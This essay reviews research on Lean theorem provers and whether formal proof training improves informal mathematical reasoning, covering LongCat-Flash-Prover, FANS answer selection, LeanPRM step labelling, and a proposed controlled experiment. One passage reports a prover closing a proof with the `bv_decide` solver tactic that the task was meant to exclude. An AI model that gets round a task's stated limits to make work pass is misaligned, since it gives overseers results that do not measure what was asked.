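*LongCat-Flash-Prover* claims a "significant leap" over Meituan's earlier models in both informal and formal reasoning, but elsewhere describes the prover's informal reasoning as "comparable" to that of LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601. The second description fits Meituan's stated aim of preserving informal ability. Even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to formal proofs, because the prover was trained on both formal and informal data. But if its informal reasoning is indeed comparable, a developer can build a strong prover without the losses seen in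 Goedel-Prover.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, separated the ability to choose a proof step from the ability to write a whole proof. Models had to show that two long expressions combining arithmetic with operations on binary digits are always equal. A simple example is

$$x+y=(x\oplus y)+2(x\wedge y)$$

Here ⊕ adds the binary digits without carrying, and ∧ marks the places that produce a carry. For x = 3 and y = 5, the right side is 6 + 2 = 8.

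Zhang and colleagues gave the models a library of such identities and asked them to choose the right one for each step of a proof. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model, chose correctly in 352 of 356 cases, compared with 258 for the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model. But when the models had to write complete Lean proofs using the library, the prover completed 12 of 100 and o4-mini completed two.

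The prover may have done better partly because it had learned to use Lean's tools. In one successful proof that Zhang and colleagues print, the model listed the relevant identities but never used them. Instead, it closed the goal with `bv_decide`, a tactic that passes the problem to an automatic solver, even though the task was meant to exclude such tactics. The comparison shows that writing accepted Lean proofs is a poor measure of how well a model chooses steps, but not that proof training made the prover worse at choosing them, because the two models also differ in size, data and training.

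### Choosing among answers with Lean

Lean can also improve informal answers without any further training of the model that writes them. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *FANS*, used it to choose among several answers to the same question. A translator combines the question with each answer to make a Lean statement, and a prover then tries to prove it. Suppose a question asks for x when 2x + 3 = 11, and the model has answered both 4 and 5:

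```lean
theorem candidate_four (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 11) : x = 4 := by
  linarith

theorem candidate_five (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 11) : x = 5 := by
  sorry
```

The first statement has a proof and the second does not, so the system selects 4. On harder questions, the prover may fail even when the answer is correct, and the system then falls back on an ordinary method, such as a majority vote or a reward model that scores each answer. Mistranslation is another risk, since it could introduce contradictory assumptions that would make both candidates provable. When FANS uses voting, it therefore accepts a verified answer only if enough samples agree on it.

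The table compares the usual selection method with FANS on two sets of high-school mathematics questions, MATH-500 (500 questions) and AMC23 (40 questions). The usual method was a majority vote for Mistral and a reward model for the other two models.

| Model that answers | MATH-500, usual method | MATH-500, with FANS | AMC23, usual method | AMC23, with FANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
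| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 62.6% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 80.8% | 81.8% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

FANS never lowered a score here, but its gains on MATH-500 were 13, 6 and 5 questions. The paper's headline improvement of 8.33% over a reward model on AMC23 is a relative gain, from 12 correct answers to 13.

The method worked best in number theory, where Lean's library is well developed. It raised DeepSeek-Math's score on those questions from 61.3% to 66.1%. It used DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and the first Goedel-Prover, so newer provers might verify more answers. Checking the proofs took about ten hours on a 100-core machine. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) addresses how to reduce the computation such proofs need.

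### Labelling training data with Lean

Lean's verdicts can also train a model that never reads or writes Lean. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used them to train a checker for proofs in ordinary language. They asked Claude models to write proofs in numbered steps, pairing each sentence with the Lean code for that step. Claude never saw Lean's messages, so it couldn't use them to correct or hide its mistakes.

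Lean then ran the code. Every step before the first failure was labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". A sound argument can fail because of a coding mistake, so a second model call classified each failure, and the team kept only the mathematical ones. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without any human labelling.

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small general model, to label the steps of an ordinary-language proof and judge the whole. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

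$$r=0.7\,R_cR_i+0.3\,V$$

R_c is the share of correct steps that the checker labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong, and the checker flags only the final one. It gets R_c = 1, R_i = 0.5 and V = 1, for a reward of 0.65. Because the two shares are multiplied, a checker that calls every step of a flawed proof correct gets a product of 0, since R_i = 0. For a proof without errors, the first part of the reward requires every label to be correct.

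The experiment also included two other copies of Qwen3-4B, trained for the same number of updates. One was trained on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels on steps in short solutions. The other was trained to solve problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows how well each copy checked informal reasoning. Each benchmark uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

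| Benchmark | Untrained | Final-answer reward | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The checker trained on Lean's labels beat the one trained on human labels in four of the five tests. It lost by 8.1 points on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while Lean's labels are stricter.

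Here too, some of the gain from training probably comes from learning the reply format. Random guessing should score 50 on Hard2Verify, but the untrained model scored 37.1, presumably because replies that the software couldn't read counted as wrong. The checker trained on human labels learned the same format, though, so format is unlikely to explain the 9.7-point gap between the two trained checkers.

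The comparison still doesn't isolate the value of Lean's labels, because the Lean-labelled examples are full proofs while the human-labelled ones are short solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a checker on the same proofs with labels from a language model, and they acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from training on proofs. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the other four tests are better evidence that the skill transfers.

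Many of the labels are also doubtful. The team had Claude Opus 5 review flagged steps without seeing their labels. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound. The checker evidently learned something useful despite this noise, but it helped only slightly in use. When it chose among 16 Olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

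Training on final answers raised the copy's score from 30.0% to 47.5% on new ordinary problems of the kind it trained on, but didn't make it better at checking ordinary proofs. If training doesn't transfer even between these two skills, there is little reason to assume that learning to write Lean will improve other skills.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite other projects that use formal checks in different ways. Theorem Prover as a Judge checks whole solutions in Lean to select fine-tuning data, while HERMES checks key steps as a model solves a problem. FoVer trained its checkers on formal reasoning and then tested them on ordinary language. It comes closer than the other two to testing whether formal skill transfers, because its training examples are themselves formal.

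Google DeepMind also trained Deep Think partly on theorem-proving data, but the model's Olympiad result is not evidence that formal proof rewards improve informal reasoning, because Lean may not have checked that data.

### Does informal skill help provers?

A model that understands the mathematics should have an advantage in Lean, but it also has to write code that Lean accepts. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* compares general models with specialised ones on translating Putnam problems into formal statements and on proving theorems from PutnamBench. It counts a translation as successful if it compiles and a language model judges it faithful.

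| Model | Statements translated, 8 attempts | Theorems proved, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.8% | 1.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.8% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.7% | 5.8% |
| Goedel's 32B translator and 32B prover | 85.9% | 6.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro translated more problems than Goedel's specialised translator but proved far fewer theorems than Goedel's prover. Meituan concludes that skill in formal proving does not readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability. It also warns that unstable connections to closed models such as Gemini may have affected those models' scores.

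Kung and colleagues found a similar gap between the scores human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's written proofs and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in Lean. The size of this gap means little, though. The experts apparently gave partial credit, since their percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems. Partial credit, which isn't available in Lean, makes the gap look larger, while the newer model and its 128 attempts per problem make it look smaller.

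Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro correct written proofs did not increase the number of problems it solved in Lean, but it raised the model's average success rate per attempt on the advanced set from 0.2% to 0.8%. The model solved only one advanced problem with the written proofs and one without them. If that was the same problem, the written proof raised its success rate there from about 6% of attempts to about 24%. An informal argument can therefore help when the model can already sometimes find the Lean proof without it.

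MathAdv has an example of this difficulty. The task is to prove that x¹³ has order 3, given that x belongs to a cyclic group of order 15 and exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal. GPT-5.4 correctly planned to show that x³ = 1, which makes x¹³ equal to x. But its Lean proof went wrong in one of the cases and used `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, on a goal that needed a different kind of argument. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 failed on the same problem by repeatedly applying a tactic that swaps the two sides of an equation.

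#### Hints and error messages

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether informal hints help. They told four models which theorem or idea to use, taking each hint from the matching multiple-choice question. The hints helped the general models DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 prove more theorems, but substantially lowered the scores of both Goedel-Prover models.

The result suggests that the provers can't use informal advice well. But it could also be another format problem, because a hint makes the prompt less like those used in training. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length could test this. If that lowered the scores as much as the hint did, the hint's content would not explain the drop.

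Error messages from Lean helped the general models more directly. With up to three turns and the same total number of attempts, GPT-5.4's score rose from 9.1% to 13.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%. Codex, an agent that used GPT-5.4 and could also search for library results, proved 21 theorems that the model had failed to prove alone. Most successful agent proofs were short. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the tools help most when the main idea is already accessible and the model only has to express it in Lean.

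ByteDance trained a separate sketch model to make that connection by turning ordinary-language reasoning into a Lean outline made of lemmas (*Seed-Prover 1.5*, 2025). The model's training reward used a written grading rubric. ByteDance says the complete system narrowed what it calls a "massive gap" between formal and ordinary-language proving. The system's overall score reflects the sketch model, the prover and the search together, so it doesn't show how much the informal reasoning contributed.

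### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether proof rewards improve informal reasoning, researchers should start with one general model and fine-tune it on a mixture of Lean proofs and ordinary mathematics. Without this stage, the model would prove too few theorems to learn from the reward. They would then make several copies and train each on the same problems:

- One copy writes Lean proofs and earns a reward when the proof passes a strict check.
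- Another writes ordinary solutions and earns a reward when the final answer is correct.
- A third spends half its training on each reward.
- A fourth gets no reinforcement learning, so its scores show what fine-tuning achieved alone.

Each problem would need a known answer and an expert-checked Lean statement. The three copies that get rewards should use equal compute, including the compute for sampling and running Lean. They should also see the same amount of general data, because otherwise one might forget less than another. The Lean statements usually contain the answer, so the copy that writes only proofs gets no practice at finding answers. The tests should therefore include both problems that ask for a proof and problems that ask for an answer.

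All the tests would use ordinary language, and the problems should be new enough that none of the copies could have seen them. Human graders would score the written proofs without knowing which copy wrote them. Separate tests of code and logic would show whether any benefit extends beyond mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, says that comparisons between generations of models must account for differences in training data, prompts, tools, contamination and inference budget. These tests need to control for the same factors.

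The researchers could distinguish lost skill from lost formatting by counting unreadable replies separately and giving every copy of the model the same brief training in answering questions before the test. If the gap disappeared after this training, the model would mainly have lost the format.

The test also has to be large. Suppose exactly one of the two copies is right on a fifth of the questions. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a difference in accuracy of five percentage points would take roughly 600 questions, and a difference of three points would take about 1,700. With the 81 direct-answer questions in MathAdv, the difference would have to be about 13 points to be detectable. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, since two runs with identical settings can produce different models.

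If the copy trained on proofs beat the one trained on answers at written proofs but not at finding answers, that would suggest that training in Lean improves rigour. If it beat the fine-tuned copy but not the one trained on answers, proof rewards would help informal reasoning, but a developer who cared only about informal reasoning could reward correct answers instead.
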